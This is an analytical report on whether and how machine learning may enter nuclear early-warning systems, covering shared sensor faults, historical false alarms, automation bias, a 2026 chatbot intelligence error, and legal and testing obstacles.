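Dual phenomenology is supposed to make false alarms extremely rare. Suppose an infrared sensor and a radar each err once in 10,000 hours, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both err in any given hour is one in 10,000 × 10,000, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each sensor's errors come from software that both of them use, so that when it fails, both give the same wrong result. This happens once in a million hours, which makes a joint error about 100 times as likely. If *q* is the error rate of each sensor and *b* the share of its errors that comes from the common software, then

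chance of a joint error = *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

If 10 percent of each sensor's errors come from software the sensors share, joint errors are about 1,000 times as likely as with independent sensors. Better sensors would do little to prevent these joint errors, because the shared software would still fail as often as before.

The two examples can be combined. If the sensors are independent and together detect 99 percent of attacks, a report confirmed by both in calm conditions means a 91 percent chance of attack. With the shared software, the chance is only 9 percent. Officers might still treat the report as confirmed, because two kinds of sensor had apparently agreed.

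A model that takes infrared and radar data together is shared software in this sense. Separate models for the two sensors are safer, but they can still fail together if the same simulator produced their training data or the same analyst mislabelled examples for both. The chance of this is hard to estimate because doing so requires observing joint failures, which should be very rare.

Designers can reduce this risk by having different teams build the two models from different data. Keeping machine learning out of the radar feed and giving it its own written rules would be safer still. Separating the sensors gives up some performance, because a joint model might recognise a dim missile that neither sensor could identify alone. That performance may be worth having for missile defence, but for a warning to the president the independent check is usually worth more. The risk comes from a particular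 design rather than from machine learning as such, and ordinary software can share faults just as easily, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed.

### A moratorium on neural networks

Saltini concluded in 2023 that the nine nuclear-armed states should adopt a moratorium on integrating neural networks, the layered models used in deep learning, into critical NC3 systems. She wanted all nine to take part, but thought the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could begin. The moratorium would last until states agreed on robust criteria for using such models, or until the models became much more reliable and easier to interpret. Her precedent was the American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, which gave the government time to reconsider its practices and helped it support a test-ban treaty.

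Her case combines several of the objections above. It begins with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029, in which American early warning relies on a deep-learning model trained on synthetic data. The model has detected every previous test launch, but it now reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles that do not exist. There is no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. Afterwards nobody can establish what caused the mistake, though some suspect a submarine drill combined with unusual weather.

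The story is effective because the model's perfect record is real but doesn't measure the risk of false alarms. Detecting every test launch shows only that the model rarely misses missiles. But the disaster also requires a government that acts on one source of warning without waiting for radar to confirm it. Under that policy, a faulty chip could cause the same disaster, and a moratorium on neural networks would not prevent it.

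Saltini later narrowed the proposal. In her November 2023 comparison of five nuclear powers, she applies the moratorium to "high-risk AI models" and offers the beginnings of a framework for identifying them. In her 2025 paper, she distinguishes firmly between rule-based software, basic machine learning and deep learning, and says that AI is most useful in narrow functions with redundancy and human oversight. A small learned filter with another system as a backup could meet that description. More recently, the Arms Control Association set out to produce a list of specific options for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations through its *Firebreaks* project, in which the European Leadership Network is a partner.

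The main reply to the original proposal is that a machine-learning filter with a conventional backup avoids most of the failures described. The filter can learn from real tracks, and if it rejects an unfamiliar missile, the backup's written rules can still pass the track to the crew. An adversary would have to deceive both the filter and the rules. The crew can examine the track without understanding the model, and a separate radar feed preserves the independent check.

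If crews see every track that either the filter or the old rules would pass, however, the filter saves no work. On the figures for Northrop's filter, they would judge 108 tracks a shift instead of 22. As a compromise, a few written rules could override the filter, for example when a track climbs and accelerates like a missile or when many tracks appear at once. If this restored a tenth of the rejected tracks, a crew would judge about 31 per shift, still far fewer than 108. The filter could still reject a missile that the override also misses, but this arrangement seems safe enough that a ban on it would be hard to justify on technical grounds.

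Saltini's argument is much stronger for software that assesses an attack. No conventional program can take over the judgement if the model fails, and officers who have come to rely on the model might find their own judgement harder to defend. A moratorium limited to models that affect the confidence rating, or that process both sensor feeds, would address the most serious failures while still allowing better filters.

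### Which stages the objections would slow

The table gives a judgement of how much each objection should delay machine learning at each stage, assuming the people who buy and test the software take the objection seriously.

| Objection | Filtering tracks | Combining sensors | Assessing an attack | Predicting an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real attack to learn from | Little | Some | Great | Great |
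| Assumptions in simulated data | Little | Some | Great | Great |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Some | Some | Great | Great |
| Deliberate deception | Some | Some | Some | Great |
| Opacity | Little | Some | Great | Some |
| Rare attacks (base rates) | Little | Some | Great | Great |
| Shared faults | Little | Great | Great | Some |

Opacity is less of a problem for prediction because analysts may have days to examine a forecast. Deception is more of a problem, since governments have long staged or concealed military preparations. Prediction also has the worst base-rate problem. Suppose a model predicts 99 percent of attacks three days ahead and gives a false warning in only 1 percent of quiet three-day periods. Even at the prior probability assumed for a crisis, one in 100,000 per hour, its warning would mean about a 7 percent chance of attack. That could justify telephoning the other side, but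 hardly anything irreversible.

Experts at a February 2025 workshop drew a similar distinction. They concluded that AI is most beneficial where stakes are low, results are easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses, but they were thinking of older, rule-based software that merges data streams. A machine-learning model that assessed an attack would fail nearly all of their conditions.

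Machine learning will therefore probably be used for filtering before these objections are answered, and if SciTec's account of FORGE is right, it already is. It could be used fairly soon to combine sensor data in designs that keep the infrared and radar results separate. Its use in assessment is harder to speed up, because better models and faster computers may reduce opacity and errors on unfamiliar inputs, but there will still be no real nuclear attack to test the models on. Officials could still decide to use a model for assessment by 2032, but they would not know its error rate in a real attack, which is the case that matters most.

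## Does machine learning help or mislead the people who judge a warning?

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, computers falsely reported nuclear attacks, and people on duty recognised the mistake. Machine learning would change what people in that role see and how much they trust it. A learned filter might have prevented the Soviet alarm of 1983. It would have made no difference to the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, and software that did more than filter could have hidden the clues that showed they were false.

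### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and its alternate command post showed a huge Soviet attack. Operators had seen false warnings before, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched at least ten fighters, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

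The warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member. Brzezinski's military assistant first called to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and the numbers may have grown as it was retold, since the National Security Archive elsewhere says the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

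Gates wrote that someone had loaded military exercise tapes by mistake, and the Pentagon told reporters the same. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. According to the U.S. Space Force, engineers were running a planned test of new software and meant to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD then set up a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live computers.

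The warning computers had therefore given officers a convincing picture of an attack that the sensors had not detected. A learned filter could not have helped, because simulated missiles that move like real ones would pass it. A model that assessed the whole attack might have done harm. Its engineers would have had no real attack to train it on, so they would probably have used simulations much like this one, and the model might have learned to recognise this kind of false attack. If officers had seen only the model's rating, they would have missed the clue that ended the alarm.

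### The faulty chip of 1980

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the next alarm for the Senate Armed Services Committee and describe it in detail in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

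Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in an order that made no sense for an attack, and SAC and the Pentagon were receiving different numbers. Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the newest coastal radar sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD.

The faulty chip was in equipment that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages. To check its lines, NORAD sent out a constant stream of messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of those zeros to 2s at random. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews had to start their engines again.

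A filter for tracks would have made no difference, because the fault arose after the analysis. A learned model could have monitored the outgoing messages for anything unusual, but NORAD solved the problem with written rules, which are easier to verify. New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone in, and NORAD changed its line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings.

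Software that combines or summarises information could have made this alarm more dangerous. SAC and the Pentagon had different numbers, which was evidence of a fault, and a program that merged them into one best estimate would have hidden the difference. A language model asked to summarise the messages might have turned random 2s into a fluent account of a growing submarine attack.

Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences, the stage above routine checks, between January 1979 and June 1980. Two dealt with the simulated attack and the chip. Another was held in October 1979, after a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The other was held in March 1980, after one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch appeared to threaten the United States. A machine-learning filter might have screened out the rocket body if its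 training data included objects falling out of orbit, but it should have let the warning about the Soviet missiles through, because they were real. Filtering would probably have prevented at most one of the four conferences.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, assured Carter that "human safeguards" would stop any false alert before it led to an irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought officers might have launched bombers or worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of these alarms, or if relations with Moscow had been more tense. His objection also matters for machine learning, because the lack of sensor detections was good evidence of a false alarm only when there was no real launch to detect.

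### The Soviet alarm of 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to Messmer, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was sceptical because an American attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and because the system was new and relatively untested. He decided the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

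Machine learning might have prevented the alarm, since Northrop Grumman built its filter to catch roughly this kind of mistake. But the light was unusual and the system was new, so a Soviet filter would have had few recordings of similar glare to learn from. It might have passed all five tracks with high confidence.

Suppose the screen had labelled each of the five tracks "missile, 97%". An officer who treated the tracks as independent evidence would put the chance that all five were false at 0.03⁵, or about one in 41 million. But the same sunlight produced all five, so the real chance would have been much closer to the 3 percent for a single track, and higher still once the officer allowed for how rare attacks are. A confidence score makes this mistake easy because it looks like a probability that needs no further adjustment.

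A track filter judges each track separately, so it would not have treated the small number of missiles as a reason for doubt, as Petrov did. It might also have weakened his doubt about the system's reliability, because an officer has less reason to distrust a system with a good record. But Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would be dangerous as a general rule. An accidental or unauthorised launch might well involve five missiles, and an officer who dismissed the warning because the attack seemed too small would fail to report a real one. His decision shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but one success is poor evidence of how often people would do so.

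### What a filter could do for a tired crew

Most of a crew's work is ruling out harmless events. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences over events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. That is more than four conferences a day in total.

Rautenbach argues that software could do some of this work without the anger, fear and prejudice that people bring to it. A filter's performance also doesn't decline at the end of a night shift. If Northrop's filter hid the tracks it rejected, a crew would have about five times as long to judge each remaining track, which would leave time to call a radar site or ask a colleague. But with fewer tracks to judge, an already monotonous job could become more so. There appear to be no public figures on how often tired warning crews misjudge tracks,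 so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A model can also pick up the biases of the people who label its data. Rautenbach cites an Amazon program for sorting job applications that favored men because most of the successful applicants in its training data were men. If analysts had tended to label ordinary Russian troop movements as threatening, a forecasting model might do the same. This is a smaller problem for a filter, because analysts can usually find out later whether a missile really flew.

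Agahi also suggests software that compares a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and software that recognises a malfunctioning sensor. Satellites were already triggering warnings by comparing signatures in 1980, so machine learning would at best improve the comparison. A separate alert about a faulty sensor seems more valuable, because it would give crews a reason to doubt a warning rather than another reason to believe it.

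### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine did not flag. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) warn that operators may trust an AI system too much, or distrust it so completely that they hesitate when speed matters. Their paper includes no measurements of either problem.

Psychologists have measured over-trust in computers on simpler tasks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time,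 even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. The situation resembles 1979, when the officers also had to believe the sensors over the computer, though the participants here were students in a laboratory rather than a trained warning crew.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to national security. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and tested whether they changed their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. People's responses also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the AI system was described.

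This suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave a warning officer more credulous than no introduction. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign participants' experience with AI, so people who learn a little about it may already be more trusting. The participants were also members of the public, with no procedures to follow and nothing at stake.

The same bias can arise with older software. Messmer notes that the American Patriot missile-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even with human operators in the loop. Using written rules instead of machine learning in a warning system would not prevent a crew from trusting it too much.

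Whether a filter reduces mistakes overall depends on how much the crew relaxes. Suppose that 100 false reports reach a crew, which wrongly accepts 1 percent of them, or one report. If a model removes 80 of the 100 and the crew then accepts 5 percent of the remaining 20, it still makes one mistake. In general, if a model removes a share *c* of false reports, the number of mistakes falls only if the crew's rate of wrongly accepting them rises by a factor of less than

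1 / (1 − *c*)

If a filter removes 80 percent of false reports, the rate at which people wrongly accept the rest can rise fivefold before the benefit is lost, or tenfold if the filter removes 90 percent. In the cockpit experiment, the share of events that students missed rose from about 3 to 41 percent, a factor of nearly 14. That factor should not be applied to missile warning, because the task was different and the experiment measured missed events, not wrongly accepted reports. Still, a similar rise in the rate of wrong acceptance would more than cancel the benefit of either filter. The remaining false reports would also tend to be the most convincing, because the model had failed to filter them out.

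Crews would get less practice too. If five crews had shared the 78 evaluations of possible threats in 1979, each would have done about 16 that year. With 80 percent fewer evaluations, each would have done about three. Exercises can replace some of that experience, provided the simulated attacks stay out of the live computers.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

A recent case shows how an AI error can get past several people. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) disclosed that American forces had prepared that spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

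Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

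According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the story depends on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but this is a judgement about what China would have done, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis.

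The incident involved intelligence analysis, not a missile-warning system. A chatbot that interprets a cargo manifest can invent a plausible claim about almost anything, whereas a track filter can only choose among a few labels. The officials could also delay the boarding to reread the report, while a warning crew has about three minutes for its first rating. But the crew can consult a second kind of sensor, which the officials apparently did not have.

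The way the mistake spread is more relevant. The second use of AI made the chatbot's guess look like an ordinary intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting. A language model might have done much the same with the random 2s of 1980. The officers who planned the boarding were humans in the loop, but the report's format gave them no reason to doubt it. A summary of warning data for the president could hide a weak source in the same way.

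Such an error could also affect nuclear warning indirectly. In the Cold War, NORAD treated strategic intelligence as a third source of evidence, alongside satellites and radars. If it still does, a false report that an adversary was preparing to attack could make officers more willing to believe a doubtful track, and so more likely to make a mistake, even if the track filter worked perfectly.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that, according to one of CNN's sources, similar errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials told CNN that the community has no single set of guidelines for using AI, and some said that AI's rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to work faster. This pressure could plausibly cause automation bias, because checking a chatbot's answer takes up some of the time the chatbot was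 supposed to save.

### Has the worry slowed adoption?

After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, the United States planned to replace the whole NORAD system with faster computers by the late 1980s, according to GAO. NORAD also changed what people did with the output. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors.

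The pattern looks similar today for the simpler jobs. The Space Force has accepted FORGE, which its contractor says contains machine learning, and there is no public sign that concern about automation bias delayed it. When CNN published its story, the Defense Innovation Unit was still inviting proposals for its "synthesis engine", which would combine data on missile threats. Concern about automation bias seems to have influenced design more, as in Northrop's plan to mark doubtful tracks instead of hiding them.

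Attack assessment may be different, since commanders do not appear to have publicly asked for a learned model to do it. They probably hold back partly because they fear misplaced trust in the model, but the lack of training data and their wish to keep the judgement for themselves would have the same effect.

It is harder to tell whether the worry has changed training, because there appears to be no public account of how the Space Force prepares crews to work with machine-learning software. Rautenbach hopes that awareness of the technology's limits will lead to better training and "a healthy degree of skepticism".

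Such training would have to include cases in which the model is wrong. Crews would have to learn both to reject false warnings and to recognize a real attack that follows one. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether controllers who had coped well with erroneous data could also have dealt with a real attack that came after it. A crew that has just seen a model mistake sunlight for five missiles may be slow to believe its next warning, even if that one is real.

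## Could law, diplomacy, testing or procurement slow adoption?

Governments have mostly responded to the danger of misplaced trust in machines by promising that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. None of these promises rules out machine learning in early warning, and some cover only the decision to launch. Practical obstacles matter more, and the biggest is the difficulty of testing software that engineers keep retraining. These obstacles could delay a machine-learning filter by months or a few years, and might keep the technology out of attack assessment altogether.

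### What governments have promised

The Department of Defense made the broadest American promise in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), in a paragraph on accidental escalation. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise covers early warning because early warning informs those decisions.

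It is less clear what the promise forbids. Suppose a learned filter discards the track of a real missile before a crew sees it. That would affect what the president learns without anyone having approved it, so on a strict reading the filter breaks the promise. But a written rule that automatically screened out sun glare would break it too, and warning systems have relied on preset thresholds for decades. The Pentagon presumably does not mean to ban those thresholds, so it must read the promise more loosely, as requiring people to judge whatever the software passes on.

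In attack assessment, an officer who approves a model's rating counts as a human in the loop even if the officer had no time to question it. The promise therefore requires a person's approval but not independent judgement. It does seem to exclude the supervisory role that General O'Shaughnessy wanted people to have in missile detection.

Two former officials explain in ChinaTalk how the sentence got into the review. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government rule this out. He remembers defence officials finding the idea weird because they could not see why anyone would want to use AI that way, and he thinks they accepted the sentence partly because they had bigger things to worry about.

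McGuire says it is "profoundly wrong" to read the promise as "no AI in NC3", and he expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning. So at least one person behind the promise never meant it to keep AI out of warning systems. The story also suggests that the Pentagon gave up very little by making the promise, so the promise is weak evidence of restraint.

Britain and France made a similar promise in a 2022 UN working paper with the United States. All three agreed to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He also notes that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military use of AI contained the same language, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

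China has promised less. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the two countries had never said this before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts was a win.

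The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a leader made the final choice. Further talks on AI between the two governments would be a natural place to extend the statement to early warning, but it is unclear whether those talks will cover nuclear weapons.

Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 counted political statements on human control from four of the five main nuclear powers, evidently the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia. In Saltini's comparison, all five emphasise human oversight of nuclear decisions, though it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it. All five also see value in AI for detecting threats early, and evidently regard this use as compatible with human oversight.

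### The United Nations resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the first UN resolution on this subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It is broader than any of the national promises. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI. Early warning is part of these systems, so the demand covers warning and assessment as well as launch.

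However, the resolution would not keep machine learning out of early warning. The Assembly assumes that some of these systems will contain AI, and it does not define control or oversight. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry out those policies. A learned filter whose output a crew checked would satisfy these terms, and a model that rated an attack for an officer to approve probably would too.

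The resolution also lacks the support of the states it is about. The United Nations lists 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, although the text cites a 2022 promise by Britain and France as an example. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

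The reluctance has causes besides AI. In committee that November, a broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5, while the nuclear one passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the nuclear resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding.

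Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a program in a warning centre uses written rules or a trained model. A state could switch from one to the other overnight without any foreign inspector knowing. Vaddi says that putting the shared statements into practice would require understanding how each military is integrating AI, which both keep secret. Saltini's proposed moratorium on high-risk AI models would face the same difficulty.

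### What Congress has enacted

American law is more likely to slow adoption, because Congress can demand documents and withhold money. So far it has passed one provision directly about AI and nuclear command, section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

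The section begins with a non-binding opinion that machine learning offers "opportunities to strengthen the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". It then makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision. This is narrower than the Pentagon's 2022 promise because it covers how the decision is carried out, but not the information behind it.

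Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop this section of the NDAA, so it should know what the drafters wanted. Its description slightly overstates the text, since strengthening the *security* of a warning network could just mean protecting it from hackers. But the section does not restrict machine learning in warning.

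The US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). Many are meant to speed up adoption. One creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials on advanced AI, and DefenseScoop reports that the committee was to assess, among other things, whether people could override AI through technical or policy controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* surveys the act's nuclear provisions and mentions none on AI in nuclear command. Congress seems to have legislated at length on AI and on nuclear weapons without connecting the two.

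The bills for fiscal 2027 might go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, including testing requirements, standards for human judgement and a list of prohibited uses. Under the AI acceleration strategy of January 2026, a Pentagon board can waive such requirements unless they are set by law. One of the prohibited uses is having AI decide a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

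A separate Senate bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. It also directs the Pentagon to adopt AI "aggressively". The limits in both proposals apply to launch, not to early warning.

The House wording could cover more. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a requirement for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. An attack assessment materially influences the decision whether to use nuclear weapons, so a broad reading would include it. But the examples in the text, such as planning operations and developing targets, concern attacks by American forces. A requirement to write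 guidelines is also far from a prohibition.

None of these provisions was law in late July 2026. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers would still have to agree on a common text, and they could change or drop any of the provisions.

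| Commitment | What people must control | Covers warning and assessment? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions that inform or execute the president's decisions | Yes | Policy, which a later administration can change |
| Britain and France, 2022 | The same, for their own leaders' decisions | Yes | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political statement |
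| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | All of NC3 | Yes | Not binding |
| Senate bill, fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch, according to PolicyRisk | Apparently not | Not law in July 2026 |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 | Guidelines for AI that influences the use of force | Possibly | Not law in July 2026 |

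### Testing a model that changes

Officials normally have to certify that new equipment is safe and reliable enough before crews rely on it for a nuclear mission. They may lack standards for certifying machine learning. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications, or for comparing it with a simpler upgrade.

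The lack of a standard could slow adoption or let it go ahead. A cautious official might refuse to approve a learned filter until a standard exists, while a less cautious one might approve it under the ordinary rules for software, since no special rule forbids it. The second may have happened with FORGE. The squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's processing software in September 2025, three months after the federation published the workshop's findings. If SciTec did put machine learning throughout the software, as it claims, the missing standard did not delay acceptance. The Space Force may also have had guidance that the workshop participants did not know about.

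Retraining makes certification harder, because the new version of a filter may fail on a track that the old one handled well. If the filter uses written rules, an engineer can see which lines have changed and test those most closely. Retraining can change all the numbers in a model slightly, and the engineer learns almost nothing from reading them.

Each version could be tested on fresh recordings. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the miss rate is no higher than 0.3 percent requires a test on 1,000 real missile tracks without a miss. The time needed to collect them depends on how many missile events occur each year, and estimates of that number differ.

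| Real missile events a year | Time to collect 1,000 new tracks | Limit on the miss rate after one year without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 | 7 weeks | 0.04% |
| 300 | 3 years and 4 months | 1% |
| 65 | 15 years | About 5% |

Engineers could retrain the filter and properly test each version every few months with 7,300 events a year, but only about once every three years with 300. By then, the filter might be out of date. They could reuse old recordings, but if they keep adjusting models to pass the same test, passing it becomes weaker evidence that a model will work on new events.

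Comparing a retrained filter with the previous version would take fairly little work. Suppose both versions examine the 6,500 potential events that the Space Force tracks in a month and disagree about 1 percent of them. Analysts could review those 65 events in a few days. This would catch most of the errors introduced by retraining, but not the mistakes that both versions make. Testing a learned filter is therefore a real but manageable burden.

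When engineers replace written rules with a learned model, they can run both on live data while the crew relies on the old system. This delays integration for as long as the trial lasts, but if it goes well, it gives officials the evidence they need to approve the switch.

Running the old and new systems in parallel means maintaining both, and the old equipment may fail before the trial ends. The two systems would be most likely to differ on missiles unlike those in the training data, but few such missiles may fly during the trial.

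The same method can hardly work for attack assessment. In some years around 1980, two alarms were serious enough for a threat assessment conference. At that rate, a model that ran alongside the officers from now until the end of 2032 would face about a dozen serious alarms and, hopefully, no attack. Officials might learn whether it mistakes a chip failure for an attack, but not whether it would recognise a real one. They could therefore never certify such a model if they required evidence from real attacks.

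Militaries might accept results from exercises in place of evidence from real attacks. They have always trained officers through exercises, and nobody proposes removing those officers because they have never seen a nuclear attack. The comparison is partly persuasive, but officers can explain their reasoning during an exercise, and their commanders have seen them make many other kinds of judgments. Depending on whether they wanted the model, commanders could use the comparison to justify adopting it or cite the lack of evidence from real attacks to refuse it.

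### Caution, security and secrecy

Officials who run nuclear systems tend to prefer proven equipment. Workshop participants with government experience said people are unwilling to take risks with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that much of it is too old to support AI. Some participants thought older leaders would be slow to trust the technology, while others had found leaders more accepting of it than their subordinates.

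The preference for proven equipment is strongest where a failure would be most visible. An officer who approves a new assessment tool would be blamed if it reported an attack that was not happening, but would get little credit if it shortened a conference by a minute. A filter for sun glare carries less risk, and the crew notices its benefit every day. This caution also fades over time, because after ten years of use a learned filter is itself proven equipment, and officials will need a reason to remove it.

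A lack of funding can also slow adoption. According to the same participants, military technology start-ups have high valuations but few products to show, and those products have little chance of entering the market without clear funding from Congress. Funding is less of an obstacle for established contractors such as SciTec and Northrop Grumman, which can add machine learning to software the government already pays for.

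Cyber security is a more specific objection. A trained model gives an attacker two extra targets: the training data and the file that holds the learned numbers. An engineer can sometimes spot malicious code by inspecting a program, but a few maliciously altered numbers look like all the others in the file. The supply chain is also longer, because developers often build on open-source tools that others maintain.

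However, security concerns have not usually stopped Pentagon purchases. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020) found that efforts to protect new weapons from cyberattack had often lagged behind the purchases. Pressure to meet cost and schedule targets sometimes reduced reliability. The paper recommended that digital systems meet clear thresholds for security and reliability before being added to the nuclear forces, and that the government develop tests suited to such systems.

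Dumbacher and Stoutland also looked at 46 programmes in or connected with nuclear modernisation. Of these, 41 were getting new or upgraded digital components, and nearly a quarter involved automation or machine learning. It is unclear how many of that quarter used machine learning, since much automation is rule-based. But the figure shows that nuclear institutions were already becoming less cautious in 2020, when, according to Dumbacher and Stoutland, security measures were lagging.

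On balance, secrecy probably makes adoption easier. It keeps many outside engineers away from the data, but those who build the software can get clearances, as Northrop's did. The people it excludes are mostly those who might object. Academics cannot show that a filter would miss a new missile if they have no access to the filter or the tracks, and journalists cannot report on unpublished tests.

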